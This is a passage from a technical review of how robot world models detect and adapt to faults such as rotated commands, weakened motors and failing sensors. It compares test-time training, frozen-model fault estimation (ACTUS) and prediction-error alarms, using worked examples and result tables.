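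Orsula and colleagues froze much the same parts of the model in their damaged space robots, but performance became unstable. A likely reason is that DreamerV3's encoder also takes the recurrent memory as input, so retraining the memory changes the latent states even when the encoder's parameters stay fixed. SimDist's encoder takes only the current sensor data, so its codes can't drift in this way.

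For the arm, SimDist retrained after each batch of 20 attempts, rather than after every action, and kept the result. Unlike AdaJEPA's loop, this schedule would give engineers time to test the new parameters before the robot used them.

### A method that keeps its changes

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, also freeze the encoder and a reward predictor, but they update the whole predictor during operation and never reset it. The stored data also carries over from one episode (one attempt at a task) to the next. They tested the method on four simulated tasks, each with two lasting changes. One change rotated every movement command by 90 degrees, so a command to move right moved the robot up or down. Another delayed commands by a step and sent them to the wrong axes.

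Over 500 episodes, prediction error fell by 83% on average. The best score from ten evaluations averaged 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.267 for the frozen model. Using the best score makes the method look slightly better than it is, but the average over the whole run was still 0.571. AdaJEPA, which Zhang and colleagues modified to plan with the reward predictor instead of a goal picture, scored only 0.297.

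To check that keeping the changes caused the improvement, they ran two versions with the same number of updates. The version that kept its changes reached 0.729, and the version that reset after each episode reached 0.289, hardly better than no adaptation.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the method for 500 episodes in unchanged conditions. The average score barely moved, but the score on the one task where the frozen model was almost perfect fell from 0.9995 to 0.952. Continual updating can therefore slightly reduce performance when there is nothing to fix. The researchers didn't test a sequence of changes or a return to the original conditions, so the results don't show whether the method causes catastrophic forgetting.

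### An error shared by every action

These experiments leave it unclear what the updates correct. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, investigated this on PushObj. Before every plan, they paused the simulator, tried nine different action chunks from exactly the same state, and compared each actual outcome with the model's prediction. A real robot couldn't run this test because it can't return to exactly the same state nine times.

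They then split the error into two parts. The offset, b, is the average error over the nine chunks, so it is the same whatever the robot does. The action-dependent part, d(a), is the remaining error for each chunk a. The prediction is therefore ẑ(a) = z⁺(a) + b + d(a), where z⁺(a) is the true outcome. The offset made up 43% to 79% of the frozen model's squared error, depending on the block shape.

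An offset might seem harmless to a planner, since it moves every prediction equally and leaves the differences between candidates unchanged. But the planner compares each prediction with a fixed goal:

```
‖ẑ(a) − g‖ = ‖z⁺(a) + d(a) − (g − b)‖
```

The right-hand side is the distance between the outcome without the offset and the point g − b. An uncorrected offset therefore has the same effect as moving the goal from g to g − b.

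For example, suppose the goal is at (10, 4), the offset is (2, 1), and there is no action-dependent error. Plan A would reach the goal exactly, and plan B would stop short of it.

| | True outcome | Prediction | Predicted distance to goal | Distance after subtracting b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | (10, 4) | (12, 5) | 2.24 | 0 |
| Plan B | (8, 3) | (10, 4) | 0 | 2.24 |

The planner chooses B because the model predicts that B will land on the goal. The robot ends up at (8, 3), which is g − b. Subtracting the offset from both predictions reverses the choice, even though the predicted difference between A and B stays the same.

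The pattern is similar but weaker in PushObj. In the frozen model's failed episodes, the robot's final error tended to point in the direction that the offset would predict, with an average cosine of 0.41 on one shape and 0.22 on another (1 would be perfect alignment).

AdaJEPA mainly corrects the offset. On an unfamiliar I-shaped block, it cut the squared offset by 54% but the action-dependent error by only 7%. To test whether correcting the offset explained AdaJEPA's success, Niu and colleagues used a version that updates only the predictor and calculated the average change it made to the predictions at each step. They then ran the planner with and without this shared shift on one familiar shape and one new one.

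| Model used by the planner | Average success |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 36.7% |
| Adapted | 65.0% |
| Frozen, plus the shared shift | 62.3% |
| Adapted, minus the shared shift | 35.0% |

The shift alone recovered 25.7 of the 28.3 points gained, or 91%. Without the shift, the millions of other small changes AdaJEPA made to its predictions did not improve planning.

In *GOALPOST*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and recovered 94% of the gain on four shapes. Random shifts of the same size didn't help, and reversing the real shift made performance worse, so its direction matters. They also tried other models and disturbances. Adding the shift helped in all 32 settings, but removing it took away most of the gain in only 18. In some of the other 14, the rest of the update also contributed.

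Zou and colleagues point out that industrial controllers have long used a comparable correction. Offset-free model predictive control estimates a constant disturbance from the gap between predicted and measured outputs and includes it in the next plan. Under suitable conditions, engineers can prove that such a controller reaches its target. The proof doesn't apply to AdaJEPA, whose shift is a by-product of general training.

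### Why last episode's correction fails

If the offset were a fixed property of the model, the robot could measure it once and keep the correction. Niu and colleagues tested this by subtracting the frozen model's recent average error from every prediction and recalculating that average after each chunk. This raised average success on the two shapes from 36.7% to 56.3%. When they reused the final correction from the previous episode, success was only 30.7%, which was worse than with no correction.

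The offset depends on where the disc and the block are. It changes slowly within an episode, so a correction from one chunk ago is still nearly right. The next episode starts with the disc and block in different positions, and the old correction was almost at right angles to the one needed. In the two-dimensional example, if the offset is still (2, 1) but the robot subtracts an old offset of (−1, 2), the remaining error is (3, −1). Its squared length is 10, compared with 5 without the correction. On PushObj, reusing the old correction likewise almost doubled the squared offset in a typical episode.

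Learned updates had the same problem. Niu and colleagues built a learner similar to AdaJEPA but with five training steps per chunk. Without resets, its success rate on PushObj was 11.3 points lower over streams of 150 episodes. With longer episodes, which allow more updates, the drop in success rate on one familiar shape grew from 10.7 points in the first 50 episodes to 24.0 in the last 50.

But not all of the offset is specific to one episode. When two episodes passed through similar positions, their offsets were similar. A learner that has seen many episodes can therefore learn which offset goes with which position, instead of applying the same correction everywhere. Action-dependent error also takes many episodes to learn, since a robot normally tries only one action in each state it visits. On the I-shaped block, this error had fallen by 1% after 10 episodes and by 18% after 100.

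### A fast learner and a slow one

Niu and colleagues' own method, sft-JEPA, uses a separate learner for each of these two jobs. The fast learner changes the predictor's last block after every chunk and resets at the end of the episode. The slow learner uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to add small corrections to all the predictor's layers without changing the original parameters. It has about 470,000 parameters, compared with the predictor's 19.9 million.

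The slow learner trains only between episodes. After the fast learner has reset, the program adds the episode's data to a store and takes two training steps on examples drawn at random from all past episodes, so that no single episode can dominate what the slow learner learns. The planner uses the original model plus the corrections from both learners, and the fast learner has to correct only the errors that the slow one has not yet removed.

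The next table gives success rates in percent. The results in the first three columns use a sampling planner. Those in the last two come from a simulated arm pressing buttons. In one, the arm's horizontal commands were always rotated by 60 degrees. In the other, the arm was worn and the rotation angle changed every episode. The table shows a version of JEPA-TTT that updates after every chunk, because it did worse in all five columns with its original settings.

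| Method | Familiar blocks | New blocks | New mazes | Fixed turn | Changing turn, worn arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 45.2 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| AdaJEPA (resets) | 74.2 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
| JEPA-TTT (keeps) | 66.7 | 58.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 | 17.3 |
| Fast learner only (resets) | 82.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 29.3 |
| Slow learner only (keeps) | 62.2 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 40.7 | 14.7 |
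| Both (sft-JEPA) | 83.7 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 30.7 |

Resetting worked better on familiar blocks, where the model already predicted the effects of actions fairly well, and when the fault changed every episode. Keeping updates worked better in the new mazes and with the fixed turn. The combination did best or nearly best in every setting and was clearly better than either learner alone on new blocks. These results all come from simulations, and even the best method succeeded only about half the time with the fixed turn and less than a third of the time with the changing one.

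### When an update is worth keeping

The success of permanent updates in JEPA-TTT is consistent with the damage they did on PushObj. Zhang and colleagues changed the effect of commands and kept the change for 500 episodes, so what the model learned in one episode still applied in the next. On PushObj, by contrast, much of the error was specific to the positions the robot happened to visit.

The same distinction may explain why AdaJEPA did so poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If a fault rotates every command by 90 degrees, a push to the left and a push to the right produce opposite errors, which largely cancel in the average and leave little offset for a quick correction to remove. ANYmal's weak motor may be similar, because the error grows with the size of the command and changes sign with its direction. Poor results under such faults are one reason to leave the model frozen and estimate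 the fault directly, as *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) does with ACTUS.

An update is therefore worth keeping if its cause will still be there next time and the robot has seen its effects in enough different situations. A blow from a broomstick is over quickly, so an update made in response to it isn't worth keeping. Socks on the model car's wheels stay on from lap to lap, and a car that erased its updates after every lap would have to relearn each time how much its wheels slip. But one lap is hardly enough to learn from, since it might include only one tight left-hand corner.

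The robot usually can't tell in advance which case it faces. Niu and colleagues call resetting "the safer default" because failing to reset can hurt performance more than resetting needlessly. With sft-JEPA, never resetting the fast learner lowered performance on PushObj by about 16 points. In the new mazes, where each layout came up about 30 times, resetting lowered performance by at most 5.6 points, and with one of the two planners the slow learner had nearly closed that gap by the end.

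Resetting also requires a suitable moment. A robot arm can reset between tasks, but a walking robot on patrol may go for hours without a natural break. Resetting in mid-stride would suddenly change the planner's predictions, while waiting until the end of the patrol would let thousands of updates build up, compared with about 20 in AdaJEPA.

The end of a task is also a good time to check for lasting faults. These methods reduce prediction error during the task, so an alarm based on the adapted model's error may never go off. To catch such faults, a program could also run the original model on each task's recordings. If the original model's error stayed high across many tasks and different situations, the cause would probably be permanent, and the slow learner or an engineer could deal with it.

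## The case for leaving the parameters fixed and correcting for the fault

If a fault rotates all of a robot's commands by 12° or weakens a motor by 40%, the robot has only one number to estimate. AdaJEPA would respond to either fault by changing millions of parameters. People who favour fixed parameters argue that many problems that seem to require learning only require estimating a few unknown quantities. A robot can do that without altering the network its engineers tested.

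Leaving the parameters fixed matters most when several programs share one network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpikeWorld* that updating a shared model for a weak motor also changes the representation used by its other tasks, such as recognising objects. They store corrections outside the network, and they confirmed that its recognition outputs for the same inputs were identical before and after adaptation. The correction still changes the commands the robot sends, so release tests have to cover it too. But engineers can test a correction made of four numbers across its whole range, which they could never do for a retrained network.

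### How ACTUS estimates a fault

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, developed ACTUS for actuation shifts. It works with a planner and a frozen world model, and follows these steps:

1. ACTUS assumes that an unknown transformation, T, alters every command before the motors execute it. For movements in a plane, four numbers describe T: a rotation, an overall gain (the strength of the movement), a difference in gain between the two axes, and a shear. Movements in space need six, three gains and three rotations.
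2. After each block of five steps, the program subtracts the frozen model's prediction from the observed latent state. The difference is the residual, r.
3. The program calculates how the prediction would have changed if T had included a little rotation, a little extra gain, and so on. This requires no training, since it only feeds slightly different commands to the same model. The results form a matrix, J.
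4. It keeps only the part of the residual that such a fault could produce. Li and colleagues call this the score.
5. It adds up the scores and raises an alarm if the total is too large to be the model's ordinary error.
6. It looks for the T under which the frozen model best explains what happened. After the alarm, it discards the current plan, plans again, and passes each planned command through the inverse of T.

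```
Residual       r ≈ J δ + ε
Score          s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r              S = sum of s over recent blocks
Information    Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J                  F = its sum over the same blocks
Test           Λ = Sᵀ F⁻¹ S / κ          alarm when Λ exceeds a limit
Estimate       δ ← δ + F⁻¹ S             repeated five times
Correction     command sent = T(δ)⁻¹ · planned command
```

Here δ contains the four or six unknown numbers, and ε is the model's own error. Σ describes how large that error normally is in each direction of the latent space, so that the test gives less weight to directions where the error is usually large. The constant κ corrects for scores varying more in normal operation than the theory predicts. Engineers measure Σ and κ from normal runs before any fault occurs. During operation, ACTUS uses a version of the test that also searches for when the fault began.

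### A rotation of 12 degrees

Suppose the latent state has three numbers: the robot's x and y position in centimetres, and the brightness of the image. A slipped joint rotates every movement by 12° anticlockwise, and somebody has also switched on a lamp. The robot tries to move 10 cm to the right, then 10 cm to the left. These figures are invented and include small errors by the model.

| | Move right | Move left |
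|---|---|---|
| Predicted change | (10, 0, 0) | (−10, 0, 0) |
| Observed change | (9.9, 1.9, 1.5) | (−9.7, −2.3, 1.5) |
| Residual, r | (−0.1, 1.9, 1.5) | (0.3, −2.3, 1.5) |
| Effect of 1° of rotation, J | (0, 0.175, 0) | (0, −0.175, 0) |
| Estimated rotation | 10.9° | 13.2° |

If all three numbers are equally reliable, the first estimate is 1.9 ÷ 0.175, or 10.9°, and the second is 13.2°. Together they give 12.0°, and repeating the calculation around that estimate to account for the curve of a rotation gives 12.1°. To move right, the robot sends the command (9.78, −2.10). The joint rotates the command by 12°, and the robot ends up about 0.2 mm from its target.

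The lamp adds to the total prediction error but doesn't affect the estimate, because no rotation could change the brightness. The two sideways errors, 1.9 and −2.3, nearly cancel when averaged, which is probably why AdaJEPA performs poorly on rotations. ACTUS instead multiplies each error by the effect a rotation would have had on that movement, so both moves count as evidence for the same angle.

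### What the correction recovers

Li and colleagues tested ACTUS on two simulated tasks, pushing a block (PushT) and moving a cube with an arm (Cube). They drew faults at random, with rotations of up to 45° and gains between 0.5 and 1.25. They compared ACTUS with five test-time adaptation methods, using the same planner and faults: AdaJEPA (Wang and colleagues), JEPA-TTT, OpTTA (Mete and colleagues), Sandwich-Residuals (Soni and colleagues), and ALRA, which trains a small correction to the model's action input. The table gives success rates in percent.

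| Method | PushT, faulty | PushT, healthy | Cube, faulty | Cube, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 65.0 | 87.3 | 37.8 | 52.0 |
| AdaJEPA | 62.7 | 84.7 | 34.7 | 48.5 |
| OpTTA | 60.0 | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| JEPA-TTT | 67.3 | 94.0 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Sandwich-Residuals | 63.4 | 84.7 | 36.8 | 48.5 |
| ALRA | 63.4 | 86.0 | 33.8 | 52.0 |
| ACTUS | 86.2 | 87.3 | 43.2 | 52.0 |

On PushT, ACTUS recovered 21.2 of the 22.3 points lost to the faults. The best of the five adaptation methods gained 2.3 points, and four of them did worse than the frozen model on both tasks. Li and colleagues think these methods may have built the fault into the predictor by fitting too many parameters to too few observations.

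Another of their comparisons supports the idea that a few numbers are enough. On PushT, they replaced ACTUS's four numbers with a general linear correction that had 110, and it recovered only 12.8 points. On Cube, the general correction had 650 numbers and did slightly worse than no correction.

The comparison favours ACTUS in two ways. Every fault belonged to the family that ACTUS assumes, and all the methods had to replan on the same schedule. On that schedule, adding ACTUS to JEPA-TTT improved success on PushT by 20.4 points. When the researchers let JEPA-TTT replan 30 times per episode, as its developers intended, the improvement was only 8.1 points. So some of the gap in the table probably comes from the schedule, though a sizeable gap remains.

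The alarm was essential. Without it, ACTUS would correct commands from the first block, whether or not there was evidence of a fault. This improved performance by less than one point when there was a fault, but lowered it by 7.5 points on Cube when there was none, because the program treated the model's own errors as a fault and changed healthy commands. Replanning immediately also helped, since waiting for the next scheduled plan lowered performance by 3.4 points on PushT and 3.1 on Cube.

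ACTUS also identifies the kind of fault. In 64 tests that combined two kinds, it correctly identified the larger one 59 times. This partly answers the cautious view's objection that an alarm doesn't identify its cause. A technician who sees that a motor's gain has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 over a month knows that the motor is wearing out, even if the robot has compensated so well that nobody noticed. ACTUS doesn't identify why the gain has dropped, so someone still has to inspect the motor.

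### Fifty episodes or one robot

These results depend on having a lot of data about the same fault. ACTUS pooled the scores of 50 episodes that all had the same fault, as if the same joint had slipped by the same amount on 50 robots. Pooling let it start correcting after one block in 86 of 90 groups on PushT and 43 of 60 on Cube. A batch of robots with the same manufacturing error might resemble this, but a worn motor usually affects one robot.

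Li and colleagues also tested a single robot running episodes one after another on Cube. Within 16 episodes, it achieved 86% of the improvement of a planner that was given the true fault. A factory arm can probably make 16 imperfect attempts without serious harm, but a drone with a failing rotor can't.

Part of the model's error looks like a fault and stays the same throughout a recording session. Li and colleagues prove that pooling more episodes from one session can't reveal a fault smaller than the normal variation between sessions. The remedy is to record some healthy operation in the same session and measure changes from that baseline. This works only if the fault begins after the baseline is recorded, so it would miss a joint that slipped overnight.

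A fault that changes over time needs a different estimator. When the gain decayed during an episode of PushT, an estimate from all the data so far recovered 12.0 points, while a Kalman filter, which gradually gives old data less weight, recovered 26.6.

### A slipped joint that the sensors missed

Li and colleagues ran the real-world test on an SO-101 robot arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. They trained a world model for each camera on the arm's own recordings, then froze both models. The arm had to reach for one of eight targets, and they measured how far its end point moved when they introduced a fault.

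One experiment offset the arm's base joint by 10° in a way that the joint sensors couldn't register. ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1° from the wrist camera's images, and correcting for it reduced the median reach error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The healthy arm's end point varied by 3.2–5.1 mm between repeats of the same reach, so the correction removed essentially all of the measurable error.

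The researchers then had three faults drawn at random and sealed before the session, so that nobody could tune the method to them. ACTUS achieved 92–94% of the error reduction that the true values gave.

This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator, but the researchers introduced the faults through software or at the interface to the motors. A joint that has actually slipped may also be loose, so its offset could vary from one movement to the next. The arm also made each reach without camera feedback during the movement. A controller that used this feedback might have corrected some of the 36 mm error without the method.

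### Correcting the prediction instead of the command

ACTUS needs a list of possible faults. Other methods leave the model frozen but correct its predictions, without assuming anything about the cause. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, do this with a running estimate of the latent state, z̄, which they call the model's belief:

```
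Corrected prediction    f(z, a) + k·e
New belief              z̄ + (f(z, a) − z) + k·e
New discrepancy         e = next observed state − new belief
```

The belief follows the corrected predictions, so any lasting error builds up in the discrepancy, e. The program adds k times e to the next prediction. Suppose the frozen model always predicts 2 units too low and k is 0.25. The first corrected prediction is still 2 units too low, but the next three are 1.5, 1.13 and 0.84 units too low. An and colleagues prove that the error in the corrected predictions disappears in the long run if k is between 0 and 2 and the model's own error settles at a constant value.

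The error kept fluctuating in their recordings, so the proof is only a rough guide. Moderate values of k reduced prediction error on all four tasks they tried, but a k of 0.75 increased it by 9% to 20%, presumably because the correction followed the latest fluctuation too closely.

The corrected model guides a diffusion policy, which produces actions by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During the last steps, the program steers the actions toward outcomes that resemble human demonstrations. On a real robot that started from unusual arm positions, the complete method raised the success rate from 40% to 80% for putting a peach in a box and from 20% to 70% for opening a drawer, with 20 trials for each figure. Prediction error on the drawer task fell by 76.4%.

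Feedback accounts for only part of those gains, because the complete method also gives more weight to the parts of the latent state that actions can influence, and the baseline policy had no guidance. In three simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 40%, 46% and 22% of the time with guidance from an uncorrected world model. Adding feedback alone changed these rates to 40%, 54% and 32%. Feedback added about 15 milliseconds to the roughly one second of computation for each batch of 15 actions.

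The program applies the same correction to every candidate action, so it should work well against the offset that Niu and colleagues measured but poorly against a rotation of the commands, where ACTUS is strongest.

*Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (Hong, Park and Pesaranghader, 2026) describes a correction of 512 numbers, one for each number in the latent state. The correction accumulates recent prediction errors, gradually reduces the weight of old ones, and starts from zero in each episode. With motors 40% weaker, it raised a simulated Walker's return from 705 to 861, compared with 985 when healthy. When a one-legged hopper's torso became 30% heavier, it raised the return from 243 to 296. It lowered the return of a simulated fish, so it may not help in every case.

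They also compared it with a program that, like ACTUS, estimates a single gain for the motors. On weakened motors, the gain estimator did better in some tests and worse in others. But the gain estimator can't represent a heavier torso, while the 512 numbers worked for both changes with the same settings.

### When the sensors are at fault

A scratched lens or a blinding light makes the sensor readings wrong, rather than the commands or predictions as in the cases so far. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) use the frozen model to decide which observations to ignore.

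For a robot with several sensors, their program finds the combination that gives the lowest surprise, the quantity A from the KL test, and disables the rest. The model must first be trained with randomly missing sensors, or their absence would raise the surprise. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the method kept earning high rewards while up to five sensors failed. At least one sensor always worked in these tests, which isn't guaranteed for a real car in thick fog. The 2025 version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also reports that performance fell steadily on all three driving tasks as the delay in camera images grew.

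When a robot has only one camera and can't switch to another, the program checks how well the model can reconstruct each image without using its memory. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the program tries to clean up the image and checks again. If the image still fails, the robot acts on the model's prediction of the latent state until a usable image arrives. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using this time for something cautious, such as pulling over. The prediction drifts from reality during the wait, so the program resets the model's memory when it ends.

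In *Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a robot finished parts of its task this way. When someone moved an object mid-task, the robot measured the object's new position with a separate tracking program, shifted its arm as far as the object had moved, and carried on from imagined states as if nothing had moved. It succeeded in 83.3% of 30 trials. A similar policy with the same tracker but no imagined states succeeded in 3.3%.

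These methods could be dangerous if the program misjudges which part has failed. When a motor weakens, the camera correctly shows that the robot has moved less than expected. A program that treated the surprise as a sensor fault would discard the correct image and continue from an imagined state in which the motor still worked. The single-camera check avoids some of this risk, because a sharp image of a slow leg should be easy to reconstruct. The search for the least surprising sensors lacks this protection because it favours whichever sensors agree with the model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when the gripper slips.

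### Faults that no correction can undo

ACTUS can correct a fault only if it belongs to the assumed family. Socks on the model car's wheels fall outside that family, and so does a jammed joint, whose gain is zero and so has no inverse. ACTUS can flag such cases because a large error remains whatever values it gives its four or six numbers, but the robot then needs one of the other responses.

Command limits restrict the correction even for faults that do fit. If a motor works at half strength, a planned command of 0.8 must be sent as 1.6, but the maximum is 1. On Cube, a planner that had the true fault from the start succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for a healthy robot. Legged robots may be affected more, because their controllers often use the motors' full strength. When Hong and colleagues scaled up the commands to make up for weakened motors, the commands hit the limit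 in at least 94% of decisions.

Developers may also limit the correction in case the estimate is wrong. Yu and colleagues capped the change to each command at 0.05. In a test where commands had only 40% of their normal effect, this raised the average reward from 415 to 423, while an unlimited correction using the true value reached 486. With a fault that large, a planned movement of 0.4 comes out as 0.16, and the capped correction raises it only to 0.18. A tight limit reduces the harm from a mistaken correction, but it also removes most of the benefit of a correct one.

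Finally, an estimate of the fault doesn't give the robot new skills. In Hong and colleagues' tests, reducing motor strength to 70% cut the return of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, from around 850 to 382. A planner given the exact strength reached only 425. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since a weaker robot can't run as fast, but some may come from a value function trained on the undamaged robot's movements.

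ANYmal could have the same problem. If one of its hind legs becomes too weak to carry weight, it needs a gait that relies on the other three legs. A planner with a corrected model might find one, but a Dreamer actor would probably need retraining.

### Combining correction with learning

A robot can correct for a fault and also update its model. When Li and colleagues added either JEPA-TTT or a version of AdaJEPA to ACTUS, success on PushT rose from 86.2% to 87.7%. Neither addition made a noticeable difference on Cube.

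The results without a fault suggest why the methods are compatible. JEPA-TTT raised the healthy PushT robot's success rate from 87.3% to 94.0%, so it was evidently correcting the model's own errors. When ACTUS corrects the commands for the fault, JEPA-TTT's updates no longer have to account for it. After a mechanic repairs the joint, the robot can drop that correction and keep what it has learned about pushing blocks.

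The combination gives up the main attraction of this approach, an unchanged network, and gains 1.5 points on one task and nothing on the other. That is a weak reason to start changing a robot's fixed parameters, but if its developers have already decided to allow small updates, adding ACTUS looks clearly worthwhile.

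## Does a large prediction error mean the robot cannot cope?

All four responses begin with an alarm about the world model, but the controller has to keep the robot working. To link the two, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) assume that DreamerV3's latent states represent unfamiliar data poorly, so a large error suggests that conditions are unfamiliar. They also assume that the policy, which learned from the same data as the world model, probably can't choose a productive action in those conditions either.

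A large prediction error can occur in familiar conditions, because some events are hard to predict however often a robot has met them. A controller may also cope with unfamiliar conditions, because it keeps receiving new sensor readings and can correct the robot's movements without having predicted them. Throughout its flight, the real quadcopter from the broomstick experiment climbed more slowly than its world model predicted, but it still flew around its square.

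### Four combinations of model and controller

If the assumption always held, a robot would only ever be in the top left or bottom right cell of this table.

| | Controller copes | Controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts well** | Walker under normal gravity | A robot arm stalls in front of its task |
| **Model predicts badly** | A planner reaches its goal although a fault alters its commands | Walker falls after gravity rises by 50% |

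The bottom left example comes from the ACTUS experiments. Li and colleagues altered the commands in TwoRoom, a simulated navigation task, with the same kinds of random rotation and gain that greatly reduced performance on PushT. The frozen planner succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% when the commands were unaltered. A prediction-error alarm in TwoRoom could have correctly detected the fault and still stopped a robot that was performing about as well as usual.

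The top right example comes from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which describes robots that stall, drift off course or confidently put an object in the wrong place. A world model should easily predict that a stalled arm will stay where it is, so the prediction error could remain low throughout the stall.

How useful the alarm is depends on how often each combination occurs. If a controller copes with nine faults in ten, then even with a detector that catches every fault and nothing else, nine alarms in ten will be unnecessary.

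### Errors that do no harm

Prediction error can come from randomness, which statisticians call aleatoric error, or from missing knowledge, which they call epistemic error. More training reduces epistemic error but not aleatoric error. A world model that has learned perfectly how a fair die behaves can only give each face a one-in-six chance, so its surprise is 1.79 nats on every roll. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly how each stone will shift under a legged robot on loose gravel. Only epistemic error suggests that the policy may lack experience too, but the basic monitor adds the two together.

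Even epistemic error can be irrelevant to the task. A policy soon settles on the routes that earn the most reward, and the world model then receives little data about anything else. Zollicoffer and colleagues give the example of a MiniGrid agent that always passes through a door from left to right. It has no reason to turn around, so its world model learns almost nothing about the back of the door.

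In the FakeGoal test, they disabled the goal on the far side of the door and counted a detection as correct only if it concerned the fake goal. The KL test's accuracy was 0.49 because it often flagged the view at the open door instead. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, its accuracy rose to 0.91. Without the extra training, the pixel-error method scored 0.46 and RIQN scored 0.21.

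Broader training removed most of the mistaken alarms without changing the test, which is encouraging, but someone had to notice that the agent had never seen the back of the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues also point out that the original alarm was technically correct, since the view was new to the model. However, the view's novelty had nothing to do with whether the agent could reach a goal.

Colour can have the same effect. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested world models that predict the latent state of the next image from an action. They either changed an object's colour or gave the model the reverse of the action actually taken, and matched the two edits by how much they altered the picture. In PushT, the colour change added about 16 times as much error as the reversed action for one model and six times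 as much for another. (The reversed action has the higher total error, because moving scenes start with a higher error than still ones.) A camera-based monitor could therefore react more strongly to a repainted block than to a motor running backwards.

The second half of Domberg and Schildbach's assumption, that an unfamiliar situation makes the policy fail, also has a counterexample. Agia and colleagues trained two simulated robots to close a box, then changed the box's size and proportions. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured how much the images differed from those of earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. These detectors don't use prediction error, so the result is evidence about unfamiliarity rather than about world models.

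### What an ensemble can separate

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train on the same data from different random starting parameters. If the data are many rolls of a fair die, every model learns to give each face a one-in-six chance, so the models agree even though none can predict the next roll. The models disagree about a slope that the robot has rarely climbed, because they have little data on it and each generalizes differently. Engineers can therefore use disagreement to tell whether a prediction error comes from missing data or randomness.

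Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, use both quantities to decide how large an error ought to be:

```
z² = average over variables of  (observed change − predicted change)² / (v_data + v_model)
```

Here v_data is the randomness that the members predict, and v_model is the disagreement between them. Suppose a prediction is off by 2 cm. On gravel, where the expected variance might be 4 cm², z² is 1 and the error is unremarkable. On a smooth floor with an expected variance of 0.04 cm², the same error gives a z² of 100. But disagreement also lowers z², so a monitor that uses this formula has to check v_model separately, or it may miss the places the models have learned least about.

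Disagreement alone would miss many faults. Just after ANYmal's leg weakens, its commands and posture are still ordinary, so all the ensemble members will predict a normal step. Their predictions will agree at least until the robot stumbles into a posture unlike any in their training data.

Members can also make the same mistake. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 on collision-free drives of a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. The recordings contained many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other steering would have caused a crash, so the model's predictions hardly changed with the steering command.

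Suppose a change in steering really moves the next latent state by 1 unit, but the model predicts 0.2. The prediction is wrong by 0.8, but it still looks much like the recorded drives, which hides the error. In some cases the ensemble's disagreement even fell as the researchers moved the command further from the recorded one. To address this, they train the model to respond more strongly to commands wherever it has plenty of data, which improved detection in simulation and on a real robot. Prediction error would also reveal the mistake, but only after the vehicle had turned toward the obstacle.

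Disagreement among an ensemble's models cannot show whether the missing knowledge matters. For example, the models would disagree about what the back of a door looks like, even though the agent does not need that information.

### Faults that disappear in an average

A fault can do serious harm without raising the average error much. The quadcopter's observation error averages the errors in 12 variables: position, velocity, acceleration and rotation speed on three axes. Suppose these errors are independent and equally noisy, and one jumps by six standard deviations.

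```
Rise in the average                     6 / 12      = 0.5
Standard deviation of the average       1 / √12     = 0.289
Rise in the average's own units         0.5 / 0.289 = 1.7
```

A jump of six standard deviations in one variable shifts the average by only 1.7 of the average's own standard deviations, well under a three-sigma limit. The variable would have to jump by 10.4 standard deviations to reach that limit. If engineers gave each variable its own limit, they would have to set it at about 3.7 standard deviations to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, and the jump of six would easily exceed it.

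Separate limits, by contrast, can miss a small rise in all the errors. If all 12 rise by one standard deviation, none comes near the limit of 3.7, but the average rises by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations and sets off the alarm. Running both checks would cover local faults, like the one in the arm's elbow, and global ones, like stronger gravity. The broomstick showed up in the average because it disturbed most of the variables, whereas the socks on the model car did not.

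Errors in a real robot often rise and fall together, which makes their average noisier than it would be if they were independent. A single jump is then even harder to detect in the average.

### Faults that lower the error

Averaging dilutes a fault, but the total error has a deeper problem, which Li and colleagues set out in Proposition 1 of the ACTUS paper. They consider the sum of squared prediction errors over n steps, weighted by how large each error normally is. A fault δ, such as a rotation of the commands, changes that sum. So does the model's own bias, θ₀, which is the fault that the model's mistakes resemble even when the robot is healthy. Compared with what the model's random error alone would produce, the expected total is higher by four terms:

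```
  Σ‖Jθ₀‖²         the model's own bias
+ 2n · θ₀ᵀF̄δ      the bias combined with the fault
+ n · h(δ)         a change in the size of the model's ordinary error
+ n · ‖δ‖²         the fault itself
```

J is the effect of a small fault on the prediction, as in the ACTUS method, and F̄ is the average information about the fault in one step. The bias term is present even without a fault. The combined term is positive when the fault adds to the bias and negative when the fault cancels it.

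Suppose a healthy robot's model makes errors as if every movement came out 3° too far anticlockwise. The next table uses invented figures and counts a 1° error in one step as 1. h(δ) is zero because a rotation doesn't change how far the robot moves.

| Fault | Bias | Bias and fault combined | Fault itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3° anticlockwise | 9 | 18 | 9 | 36 |
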